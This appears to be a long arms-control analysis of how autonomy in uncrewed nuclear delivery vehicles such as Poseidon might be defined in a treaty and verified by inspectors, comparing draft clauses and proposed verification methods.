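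The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, urging nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep humans in control of any nuclear command, control and communications system that uses AI. It also asks them to "operationalize" those policies, which goes beyond affirming a principle. The resolution is a recommendation, and it concerns the systems that pass information and orders to nuclear forces. It does not limit what a vehicle may do on its own after receiving an order. A separate resolution led to informal exchanges on military AI in general. In July 2026, Kimball described those exchanges as inconclusive.

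By then, the Arms Control Association could find no agreed definitions of human control and no active talks among the major nuclear powers about enforcing it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposed that states physically separate AI used for early warning from launch authority and bar AI from selecting targets in war plans. He also called for regular reports and independent audits. Audits would provide an outside check that the pledges now lack, but the proposals concern command systems and planning far more than how a weapon behaves once under way.

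### Shenzhen, on paper and on television

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. These plans resemble the notices and hot line of 1971, but the published list does not define an AI incident or mention AI in nuclear command.

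Two months later in Shenzhen, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced their dialogue on nuclear risks. Their declaration, published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), also repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". It did not mention AI or human control, or give a date for the dialogue. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

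Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a Chinese account of a separate meeting between the two presidents, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view, not as something the presidents agreed on, and does not connect it to nuclear weapons.

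American officials went further when they spoke about the meeting. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, as quoted in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent described the agreement in three ways:

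- Humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

Xi's published remarks and the 2024 statement make some such understanding plausible. But it appears in neither Chinese text, and Bessent's versions of it would have different consequences. The last version would be satisfied if a human ordered the nuclear strike, whatever the weapon did afterwards. The second might apply to a weapon that made decisions on its way to the target, depending on what counts as "autonomous" and as part of the action.

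Even the broadest version of the understanding between Trump and Xi that Bessent described would not bind Russia, which has built both Poseidon and Burevestnik. Putin joined only the three-way declaration.

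## Can autonomy be defined tightly enough for a treaty?

In Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks, AI would not be "autonomous for major military actions", but he did not explain what would count as autonomous. Treaty drafters would need a definition that two hostile governments could apply in the same way. Range can be measured in kilometres and throw-weight in kilograms, but autonomy has no unit, and specialists have found it hard to put on a single scale.

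### Why there is no single scale

Engineers used to rank machines by "level of autonomy". Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a well-known scale in 1978 with ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that decides everything for itself.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, argued that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how it and its operators share the work. A machine can also be at different levels for different functions at the same time, and those levels can change during a mission. A silo-based missile, for example, would score near the bottom for choosing its target, because planners do that, and at the top for navigation. Averaging the two scores would not give a treaty drafter a useful measure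 of the missile's autonomy.

Paul Scharre, one of the authors of *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, proposed a different approach in a speech to diplomats, published as CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group. Scharre separated three dimensions of autonomy:

- The relationship between human and machine. A semi-autonomous machine stops and waits for a human to approve its next action. A supervised one carries on unless a human intervenes. With a fully autonomous one, the human cannot intervene.
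- The complexity of the machine. People call machines automatic, automated, autonomous or intelligent as they become more complex, but nobody has drawn clear boundaries between these words.
- The task that the machine performs.

Scharre considered the task the most important factor in describing a machine's autonomy. He pointed out that a toaster and a landmine are both very simple automatic devices but do very different things. He recommended asking, for each task, whether a human does it, a machine does it under supervision, or a machine does it and nobody can intervene.

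The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons by a single task: once activated, they can select and engage (attack) targets without further human intervention. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes this as the predominant view.

In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States said it had developed the definition after surveying how its forces used advanced weapons. The definition covers systems such as Aegis and Phalanx, which defend warships against incoming missiles and have been in service for decades. Better software does not make the definition obsolete, because it depends on whether people can rely on the weapon to select targets, not on how sophisticated the software is.

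The Pentagon has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. According to the Congressional Research Service, this category includes some "fire and forget" guided missiles, which need no further instructions after launch.

### The working definition at the United Nations

Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report that defines a lethal autonomous weapon system. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed to it.

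*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the law professor Aurel Sari, quotes the main sentence, which describes a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, read out the group's understanding of this paragraph before its adoption without a vote that evening, according to a United Nations transcript. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. A system falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the target, or a specific group of targets such as a particular formation. It falls inside if they have named only a category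 of target and left the system to decide which members to attack.

The exclusion for targets chosen by humans caused much of the argument. Ireland called it a loophole on 31 August, in a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The Irish delegate said the operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. Brazil and Pakistan had similar concerns, and Brazil proposed that the exclusion also take account of the timing and circumstances of the attack.

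According to the United Nations transcript, Israel replied the next day that the essential question was who determined the target, not when. China added that some weapons since the First World War had gone off passively, so their operators could not know in advance when they would attack. A definition that depended on timing would include many weapons that nobody considers autonomous. Singapore pointed out that an operator can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but not determine them. The understanding that In den Bosch read out mentioned neither timing nor circumstances.

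Delegates also disagreed about the word "lethal", though this dispute hardly matters for nuclear weapons. Greece considered lethality crucial to the definition, while Belgium feared that emphasising it would exclude cyber weapons and others that do not kill directly.

Sari's objection would matter more to a treaty that counts objects. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment a weapon could work without. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording, "operating together", is looser. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the components involved may change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to list them in advance. In den Bosch maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old.

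The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was more satisfied with the draft definition than with the accompanying rules. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls the definition "workable and principled" and asks governments not to narrow it, but also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The rules became weaker before the group adopted the report. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI.

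Türkiye accepted the definition as a description that did not limit future agreements. It also understood the rules on human control to allow a weapon to navigate and protect itself within limits a human had authorised. On that reading, a torpedo could dodge its pursuers without special permission.

### The review conference of November 2026

Supporters of a binding treaty hoped that the convention's review conference would open negotiations based on this report. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so any one government could block negotiations.

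The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law was enough, and had told a preparatory meeting in September that states should decide for themselves how to control such weapons, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal changed during the final night. A text proposed at about two in the morning on 21 November would have had governments "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone from the text.

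The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Until then, the September definition remains a "working characterization", as In den Bosch called it.

### A target chosen before launch

Even a binding version would probably leave out most of the nuclear weapons in this debate. The convention deals with conventional arms, and a definition based on selecting targets would also exclude weapons that, as the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) puts it, "merely deliver force against a target a human has chosen in advance". That article, also by Sari, gives the Israeli Harpy as an example of a weapon that selects its own target. Its operators can launch it without knowing where any target is. It circles over an area, searches for radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives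 on a match.

A Poseidon sent to New York harbour would therefore fall outside the UN definition, and the Pentagon would class it as semi-autonomous. The much smaller Harpy would meet both the UN and Pentagon definitions of an autonomous weapon. In his 2015 speech, Scharre compared uncrewed vehicles that strike "pre-approved fixed targets" to existing cruise missiles, and said that a person remained in the loop for choosing the target.

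Moving targets complicate this because the same torpedo, running the same software, could meet the UN definition under one set of orders but not another. Putin has said that Poseidon could attack aircraft carrier groups. If it were ordered to find and sink any American carrier in the North Atlantic, and could do so alone, it would meet the definition. If its orders named one carrier group, the exclusion would apply, because humans would have determined a specific group of targets.

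The exclusion can cover weapons that make quite difficult choices. CNAS (2021) describes an American army missile designed to carry six small guided weapons to a group of targets that human operators had selected. Each weapon would then have searched for an armoured vehicle and attacked it. If the operators had selected a particular tank column, the system would have fallen outside the UN definition even though nobody had chosen which tanks to hit.

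An exclusion that depends on the orders for each attack can work in the law of war, which applies to each attack separately. A treaty that counts weapons needs a classification that stays the same between attacks, like the one SALT II's type rule provided for MIRVs.

A more basic difference is that the Geneva talks are mainly about protecting civilians, who are endangered by a weapon that can't distinguish a rocket launcher from a civilian van. When a nuclear weapon is aimed at a city, the target has already been chosen, and the worry is whether anybody can still stop the attack. Scharre made a related point about undersea weapons. He said they threaten few civilians where they operate but could be "quite troubling" for strategic stability.

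Ireland's complaint comes closest to the nuclear problem. A target that a human chose two days ago may be one that nobody wants to attack now.

### Five draft clauses

A nuclear treaty could start from a different property. Each clause below states one candidate in a single sentence. "Release" means launch for a missile or torpedo and take-off for a bomber.

1. A nuclear delivery vehicle counts if it has no compartment for a crew.
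2. A nuclear delivery vehicle counts if, after release, it can arm its warhead or attack without a further human command.
3. A nuclear delivery vehicle counts if no human can stop, redirect or disarm it after release.
4. A nuclear delivery vehicle counts if it can operate for more than six hours after release, with its warhead on board, without human contact.
5. A nuclear delivery vehicle counts if, after release, it can switch to a target that no human has selected.

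The table applies them to a silo-based ballistic missile, an air-launched nuclear cruise missile with no radio link, a crewed bomber with gravity bombs, the hypothetical uncrewed bomber described earlier with a range of 10,000 kilometres, and Poseidon. "Yes" means the vehicle would count.

| | Ballistic missile | Cruise missile | Crewed bomber | Uncrewed bomber | Poseidon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
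| 1. No crew | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. No approval after release | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on design | Unknown |
| 3. No recall | Yes | Yes | No, until it drops its bombs | Depends on design | Unknown |
| 4. Six hours without contact | No | No | No | Depends on design | Probably yes |
| 5. New target without a human | No | No | No | Depends on design | Unknown, no evidence that it can |

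### The clauses that include every missile

The first three clauses would all cover ordinary ballistic missiles. A category for autonomy that included American Minuteman missiles and Russian silo-based missiles would mostly repeat the existing limits on launchers.

The crew clause is the easiest to apply. It refers to a crew compartment so that a B-21 with a cockpit would fall outside the category even when it flew without a crew. But the clause puts a bomber flown by a pilot on the ground in the same category as one that makes all its own decisions, so it defines uncrewed vehicles, whatever their degree of autonomy.

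The approval clause would cover either every missile or none, depending on when approval must come. Humans approve a missile attack before launch, and the warhead then finishes arming by itself. All missiles would therefore count as autonomous if the clause required approval after launch, but not if approval before launch were enough.

A narrower definition might be more useful. It would count only vehicles designed to attack without a human having ordered that attack. This would exclude ordinary missiles and bombers, as well as a Poseidon that waited on the seabed for a coded order, but include a Poseidon designed to attack after losing contact with home. Governments would be unlikely to declare such weapons and accept a quota for them, so this definition would make more sense for a ban than for a counting rule.

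The recall clause better reflects what people fear about a two-day voyage, but it might misclassify some weapons. Every silo-based missile would count as autonomous unless it had a device like the one Frankel proposed for destroying missiles in flight. Poseidon might not count if Russia had given it a receiver and a command to stop. Negotiators would have to agree on how reliable a recall system must be, and under what wartime conditions, for both sides to interpret the clause the same way.

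### The clause that might include nothing

The clause on changing targets is closest to the Pentagon and UN definitions and shares their weakness here. It excludes ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and crewed bombers, as a drafter would want, but it also excludes a Poseidon torpedo sent to a harbour that planners had chosen, however long it travelled and whatever it did to avoid pursuit. On present evidence, the clause might not cover any deployed nuclear weapon.

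If the clause counted any vehicle that could change its target after release, it would include crewed bombers, because their crews can receive new orders in flight. The draft's test is therefore whether a human selected the new target.

Even then, "selected" leaves room for dispute. Planners could store ten harbours as targets in a vehicle's memory and let it choose whichever was easiest to reach. A human would have approved all ten but would not have decided which one to destroy. The same question arises with the Russian missiles that reportedly revert to stored wartime targets. Under the draft they would not count, because planners once selected those targets.

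The delegates in Geneva disagreed about a comparable case. Norway thought that a convoy moving down a particular road was a specific group of targets, but that three named enemy soldiers in different parts of a battlefield were not. By that standard, ten harbours on two coasts would probably be too scattered to qualify for the exclusion. They might qualify under In den Bosch's explanation, in which the only test was whether the personnel had determined the grouping themselves.

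This clause could still be a useful precaution, since it would apply to a future weapon that searched for nuclear targets by itself, but it would not deal with the weapons that prompted the debate.

### A limit measured in hours

Of the five clauses, the time clause provides the most usable dividing line. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to arrive. A cruise missile takes a little over three hours to fly 3,000 kilometres at about 900 kilometres an hour. At the same speed, the uncrewed bomber would take about eleven hours to cover 10,000 kilometres. Russia says Burevestnik flew for 15 hours in its October 2025 test. Poseidon would take about 77 hours to cover its reported range of 10,000 kilometres at its reported speed of 70 knots.

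Six hours is arbitrary, but any limit between about four and eleven hours would separate these vehicles the same way. The clause has to refer to what a vehicle can do, as a range limit does. Otherwise, a Poseidon would not count if it were released five hours from its target but would count if it were released farther away.

A clause about weapons that are "armed" without human contact would create a loophole, because a warhead may finish arming only in the last moments before an attack. An owner could truthfully say that a torpedo had crossed the Atlantic unarmed. The draft avoids this by making the test whether the warhead is on board.

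"Human contact" is harder to define. It could mean a two-way exchange between the vehicle and its operators, or a single broadcast that the vehicle receives without replying. A vehicle that shut itself down unless its operators contacted it every five hours would not count under the draft. Its owner could change that setting, and the vehicle would then count even though it looked the same.

A stricter version would leave out contact and count every nuclear delivery vehicle that has no crew compartment and can operate for more than six hours after release. Poseidon, Burevestnik and the uncrewed bomber would all count, even if humans could stay in contact with them throughout. So would a propeller-driven nuclear drone that needed 20 hours to fly the distance a cruise missile covers in three. SALT II's negotiators accepted this kind of overcounting for MIRVs.

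The drawback is that the clause would measure autonomy only indirectly, through endurance. Endurance shows how long a vehicle could operate alone, but not what it would do during that time. Still, how long it could operate alone may matter more if the weapon is already under way when its owner agrees to a ceasefire.

### Exemptions by name

Arms control negotiators could reply that this standard for a definition is too strict. SALT II listed bombers and exempted the Tupolev-142 by name, and New START worked for years without a definition of "missile". Ireland's delegate made much the same argument in Geneva, calling the search for a watertight definition "futile" and doubting that the right words existed.

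This reply helps the crew clause most. Negotiators could keep the clause and exempt ICBMs, SLBMs and the cruise missiles that heavy bombers carry, which they already know how to describe. The clause would still cover Poseidon and the uncrewed bomber. It would also cover Burevestnik and ordinary nuclear cruise missiles launched from land or ships, unless the negotiators exempted those as well. A new kind of uncrewed vehicle would count from the start, without anyone having to decide how autonomous it was.

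The exemptions would be awkward in principle, because the treaty would cover a bomber that a human pilot flies by radio but not missiles that nobody can recall. But governments have accepted odder results, such as New START's rule that counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

A treaty could also count Poseidon by name, without a general definition. That would work until Russia built a successor under a different name, so the treaty could add a clause on future types, as SALT II did for bombers. It might count "Poseidon, Burevestnik and any other nuclear delivery vehicle without a crew compartment that can operate for more than six hours after release". Naming the current weapons would prevent arguments about whether they count, and the time limit would apply to later ones.

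Naming weapons in a treaty would help much less with the clauses on approval and changing targets. A software update could let one Poseidon select its own target harbour while another was still limited to the one it was assigned, and both would have the same name.

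## Could inspectors tell how autonomous a weapon is?

Suppose American inspectors found two Poseidon torpedoes at a Russian naval base, and only one could switch its target from one harbour to another by itself. The two would have the same hull, reactor and warhead and differ only in their software, so the inspectors could not tell them apart by measuring them.

Inspectors might be able to tell how autonomous a weapon is by reading its software, but the answer would hold only for that day. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who studies disarmament, points out that armed forces would consider such an inspection much too intrusive, and that even if they allowed one, they could load modified software soon afterwards. He was writing about conventional drones, and concluded that nobody could realistically confirm in advance that such a weapon was unable to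 attack by itself.

### How fast a limit could fail

A treaty limit can work even if a country could break it. Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defence secretary, said that effective verification should detect any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, adopts the same standard. Meeting it depends on how long a country needs to break out of the limit compared with how long the other side needs to notice.

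The B-52 shows how long a change to hardware can take. Under New START, the United States removed 30 active B-52s from nuclear service. According to a Russian letter of complaint quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, technicians took out the switch that enables nuclear weapons and its connection box, fitted a plate to block the switch, removed cable connectors and capped the wiring.

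A law signed in December 2024 allows the Air Force to reverse these changes now that New START has expired. According to Scappatura and Tanter, if the Air Force uses this authority, it must start within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by 31 December 2029, almost 47 months after the expiry. The Senate Armed Services Committee had wanted to order the work, but the final law left the decision to the executive branch (Liang 2025, *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*).

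In an emergency, technicians could presumably finish the work long before the 2029 deadline. The Air Force estimated that it would cost $4.5 million for about 30 bombers, or $150,000 each, and an official in its B-52 office called the job "relatively easy".

No published estimate gives a time in minutes or hours for changing a weapon's software. Mittelsteadt writes only that an owner could change a system's code "immediately after" an inspection. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) compares converting some weapons to full autonomy with throwing a switch.

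The time needed to convert a torpedo can only be roughly inferred. The closest precedent is the detargeting of missiles, which either country could reportedly have reversed in seconds to minutes. If a torpedo's owner had only disabled the forbidden function, turning it back on might take about as long. Loading and checking a new program would take longer. If it took two hours per torpedo, one team would need 12 hours to convert all six Poseidons that the *Khabarovsk* can reportedly carry. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year across the other side's whole force, or one every 20 days on average.

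That estimate covers only the last step. Engineers would first have to write and test the software, which could take years. The estimate also applies only if technicians can reach the weapon. A Poseidon waiting on the seabed would have to come back or receive the new program through deep water.

The two kinds of breakout also have different military effects. Thirty more nuclear B-52s could carry 600 more cruise missiles, while new software adds no warheads.

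Even with the B-52, Russia complained that inspectors could not confirm by eye that the changes were irreversible. But the United States made the converted bombers identifiable from the outside to help Russia monitor them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and TWZ notes that nuclear-capable B-52s have a pair of prominent antennas on the rear fuselage. An observer who saw those antennas on a converted bomber would have reason to ask questions, but new software gives no such visible sign.

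### The main proposals

Researchers have suggested several ways around this problem, nearly all of them for conventional drones.

| What inspectors would examine | What it could show | What it could give away | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew compartments, engines, radio links and chips | Whether a crew could be on board, how long the vehicle can run, whether it can receive orders | Some details of the design | Treaties have long used external features; nobody has used chip checks in a treaty |
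| Tests and telemetry | Some of what the vehicle can do | Performance and tactics | Well established for missiles, much less so for underwater vehicles |
| Software that controls critical functions | Which parts of the system can order an attack | Arming and command systems | Concept only |
| Sealed records of attacks | Whether a human gave the order | Little, until the owner hands over a record | Concept that uses existing software |
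| Captured vehicles and wreckage | Whether a particular vehicle could take orders from a human | Anything investigators can recover | Investigators already do this with drones, but not for a treaty |

### Cockpits, antennas and chips

Gubrud and Altmann point out that most armed uncrewed vehicles have no room for a crew, so inspectors could easily tell them from crewed ones. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would therefore be straightforward to check. Altmann still thinks such a ban would be the best solution for conventional weapons, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and attachment points under the wings. But he considers it too late, since about 40 countries own armed drones and will not give them up.

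A treaty may still be able to limit all uncrewed nuclear weapons other than missiles before many countries come to depend on them. Governments appear to have publicly announced only two, Russia's Poseidon and North Korea's Haeil.

Inspectors could also estimate how long a vehicle can operate from its fuel tanks, batteries or reactor, which would help them check the draft six-hour clause. They would not need precise figures for a vehicle like Poseidon, which is supposed to run for days. The clause's condition about human contact would be harder to check, but the stricter version leaves it out.

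Inspectors could learn more from the absence of a communication link than from its presence. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that if a captured drone cannot receive remote commands, it probably operated autonomously. Humans also could not recall a torpedo that has no receiver. Finding a receiver would prove much less, because the software might ignore it or the signal might not get through in a war.

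Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for AI chips, the specialised processors that run most demanding AI software. This is less intrusive than reading code, because an inspector can't learn much about a chip's design by looking at it. Kallenborn goes further, saying the absence of such a chip would be strong evidence that a drone has no autonomous capabilities.

That claim is too strong for a nuclear torpedo. Ordinary processors can also run AI programs, though more slowly, as Mittelsteadt acknowledges, and a torpedo on a two-day voyage has plenty of time to run them. A program that chose the least defended of ten stored harbours might not even need AI, and the Tomahawk's terrain matching ran on 1970s computers.

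### What observers could learn from tests

Militarily useful autonomous weapons would probably need extensive testing in fully autonomous mode, and Gubrud and Altmann think a government would struggle to hide such testing on a large scale. The MIRV rule in SALT II relied on similar reasoning.

Outsiders often notice signs of a test, as they did at Burevestnik's Arctic test site in August 2026. But they can know that a test took place without knowing who or what made the decisions during it.

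Kallenborn suggests looking for behaviour that humans could not have produced, such as a weapon reacting faster than any operator could, or hundreds of drones, too many for a team to control, adjusting to events together. He notes that drones following pre-programmed routes can look similar. Neither sign would help much with Poseidon, which would travel alone and could change course slowly enough for a human to have ordered it.

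Telemetry might help if it included a log of every command the torpedo received. Observers could then compare the log with the torpedo's movements, and any turn without a matching command would have come from the onboard computer or a stored route. But the log would show a rival navy how the torpedo responds to pursuit. New START's limited exchange of telemetry covered only ballistic missiles. Developers can also test much of a vehicle's decision-making in computer simulations, which satellites and ships can't observe.

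A rule requiring a means of recall would be easier to check by demonstration than a rule against changing targets. Russia could invite American observers to watch a Poseidon torpedo stop when ordered to, which would show that humans could recall that torpedo, with the software it had that day and under those conditions. But no series of demonstrations could show that a torpedo never picks a new target by itself, because the software might do so only in a situation that the tests left out. Under either rule, the owner could replace the software after the observers went home.

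### Inspecting only part of the software

Many experts have assumed that inspectors would have to read all of a weapon's software, since a program hidden in any part of it might control the attack. Mittelsteadt argues that reading it all is unrealistic because governments keep the code secret, AI leaves no visible trace when it runs, and machine learning can produce programs that even skilled engineers cannot interpret.

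His alternative is to inspect only the parts that matter:

1. The governments agree which functions AI must not control, such as firing a weapon.
2. Engineers place the components that carry out those functions in a "verification zone", which inspectors may examine. The rest of the system, including the operating system, goes into closed "quarantine zones".
3. Inspectors assume that every quarantine zone contains AI.
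4. They trace the instructions that enter the verification zone back to their sources. If an order to fire could come from a quarantine zone, the inspectors cannot confirm that the weapon complies. If it can come only from a human operator, they can.

On a drone, for example, inspectors could examine the part that releases weapons while the fuel system stayed closed to them. Engineers could leave out wiring between the two, or they could send all instructions between them through a small program called a checkpoint. The checkpoint might let a navigation AI pass along a target's coordinates but block any order to fire. Inspectors could read this short program far more easily than a whole operating system.

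With this approach, inspectors don't need to understand the AI, only to establish that it cannot reach certain functions. But existing weapons don't separate the AI from those functions, and doing so would probably require new designs. Mittelsteadt describes his paper as "a list of possibilities, not answers".

The method is harder to apply to nuclear weapons. Mittelsteadt expects governments to keep their most secret technology out of the verification zones, which is plausible for a drone's bomb release. On Poseidon, however, inspectors would be interested in arming, target selection and the response to a recall order, and the components that control these functions are probably among the most secret in the weapon. An inspector who learned how a checkpoint recognised a genuine order would also learn something about how an enemy might block or forge one. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model,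 this limit could easily need more monitoring than the owner can safely allow.

A drone has an operator who gives orders during the attack, while a nuclear missile or torpedo may take its instructions from memory that humans filled before launch. Inspectors would have to find out who or what could change that memory after launch. A mechanical lock that blocked changes to the target memory from launch onwards might partly solve this, because inspectors could check the lock without reading the targets. The lock would not help if the memory already held ten harbours and the software could choose among them.

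### Keeping track of changes

An inspection would be more useful if inspectors could tell later whether the software had changed. Mittelsteadt proposes using a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The Book of Genesis, for example, becomes 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the text from the string. Inspectors could record the software's hash and calculate it again at the next visit. A device on the weapon could also transmit the hash between visits.

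Hashing is a mature technology with little risk of revealing secrets, but a matching hash shows only that the inspected files have not changed, not that the weapon runs only those files. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues make this point about radiation detectors in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024). A hash of a program would not reveal that somebody had changed a separate setting that controls which additional software the program loads.

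Inspectors would also have to return after every routine update, because correcting a minor error would change the hash just as adding a forbidden function would. A submarine commander could hardly let the torpedoes on board transmit regular signals, which might reveal the submarine's position.

A different method would monitor the faint electromagnetic radiation that computers emit. A sensor attached to the weapon would record the normal patterns and then flag any new ones. Mittelsteadt cites research funded by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in which a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. But the weapon sensor he describes does not yet exist, and wear, jamming equipment and nearby power lines can all change a computer's emissions. These emissions can also reveal what a computer is doing and even parts of its code, so the owner of a nuclear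 weapon would have good reason to refuse a rival's sensor.

### Sealed records of who gave the order

Gubrud and Altmann accept that inspectors cannot prove the absence of an autonomous mode. They propose instead to check afterwards whether a human ordered each attack. The scheme, which Altmann described again in 2024, would work like this:

1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who was responsible. The weapon separately records when it fired. The owner keeps both records.
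2. A device called a "glass box", whose design is open to everyone, computes a hash of each record and stores it with the time.
3. Inspectors from an international organisation collect the hashes, which tell them nothing about the fighting.
4. Later, the organisation asks for the full record of a particular attack, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. If the record produces the same hash, the owner has not altered it. The time of the human's command must also come before the time of the shot.

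Altmann expects the owner to wait some months before handing over a record, though probably not much more than a year, so that the information no longer helps an enemy. He thinks the cost would be negligible because armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks and the necessary software is in wide use. He says researchers still need to build and test the system and study how governments might cheat.

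This idea is promising for drones. It would make an invented human order much harder to pass off as real, though it would not show whether the operator had thought about the attack or just pressed a button. A government caught using autonomous weapons would face consequences during the war or soon after.

A record that inspectors examine a year after a nuclear attack would come too late to help anyone respond, so it would fail Nitze's test. The explosion would also destroy the record on the weapon. Altmann suggests that a weapon that destroys itself in an attack could first send its record to the control station, but a torpedo in deep water might be unable to do so.

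The records could also be accurate but fail to show whether a human chose the target. If a Russian crew launched a Poseidon at one harbour and the weapon's software then selected another, the control station's record would still show that humans had ordered the attack.

Gubrud and Altmann considered their measures sufficient for autonomous weapons used against people and "nonstrategic military targets", but wrote that strategic weapons might need stronger ones.

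Sealed records might be more useful for nuclear patrols than for nuclear attacks. An uncrewed bomber that returned to base could bring back a log of its contacts with human operators. Inspectors could check in peacetime whether it had ever gone more than six hours without contact. The owner could release the times of contact without revealing the route. But the log would show only how the owner had used the bomber on that patrol, and the draft clause depends on what the bomber can do.

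### Evidence from wreckage

Kallenborn also wants investigators to examine weapons after use, but without relying on the owner's cooperation. Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones and lost many of them. Investigators can recover flight logs, images and components from the wreckage, and may be able to work out how a drone's hardware and software fit together and whether a human could have controlled it. Kallenborn warns that military drones may use encryption or self-destruct to prevent this, and does not expect forensics to settle every case.

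Very little of this would apply to nuclear weapons. Governments build them in small numbers and rarely lose them, and an exploded weapon leaves no computer to study. The main exception would be a vehicle lost during a test, such as a sunken torpedo. A rival government that recovered it could learn a lot, but no treaty could depend on such accidents.

Kallenborn also mentions intercepted communications, published policies, military doctrine and training. These may be more valuable in the nuclear case because they can reveal a plan before anyone carries it out. For example, American intelligence might find out if Russian crews trained to release Poseidons that would attack after losing contact with home. But the United States might be unable to present that evidence in a treaty commission without exposing its source, and Russia could deny it.

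### The trouble with a simple detector

Any method that uses inspection equipment also requires both sides to trust that equipment. The host wants to be sure that it will not collect secrets, and arms controllers call this check certification. The inspectors want to be sure that the host has not altered it to give false readings, and this check is called authentication.

The two checks already conflicted under New START, whose inspectors used nothing more complicated than neutron detectors connected to commercial counters. Vavrek and colleagues describe the procedure for equipment that the inspectors supplied:

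1. They sent the equipment, or copies of it, to the host country 30 days before an inspection.
2. The host could spend eight hours examining it and partly take it apart, with the inspectors present.
3. Between uses, the equipment stayed in a building that the host controlled.

These steps protected the host's secrets but gave the host opportunities to tamper. For their own check, the inspectors mostly held a known radioactive source near the detector and confirmed that the count went up. They did little to test whether anyone had altered the counter's software.

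Vavrek and colleagues tested a stronger check in the lab. They ran a radiation detector through a random series of settings, recorded its output, and repeated the same series after somebody might have tampered with it. Radioactive decay is random, so the results never matched exactly, and they tested whether the differences were larger than chance would explain. The method detected both kinds of tampering they tried. The researchers still consider authentication "an open problem in arms control", and expect it to become harder if future treaties require more complicated measurements.

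A tool for examining a torpedo's software would be much more complicated than a neutron counter. The counter produces a single number, and the host can predict roughly what it will reveal. A tool that reads code could collect far more than the treaty requires, so the host would want to inspect it more thoroughly. But the longer the host had the tool, the less the inspectors could trust it. They would also have to trust that the weapon's computer was giving the tool the software it actually runs.

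### The dispute over whether verification is possible

In 2021 the U.S. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control for weapons with AI "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended research to change that. Altmann cited this judgement in 2024 but argued that sealed records could provide adequate verification.

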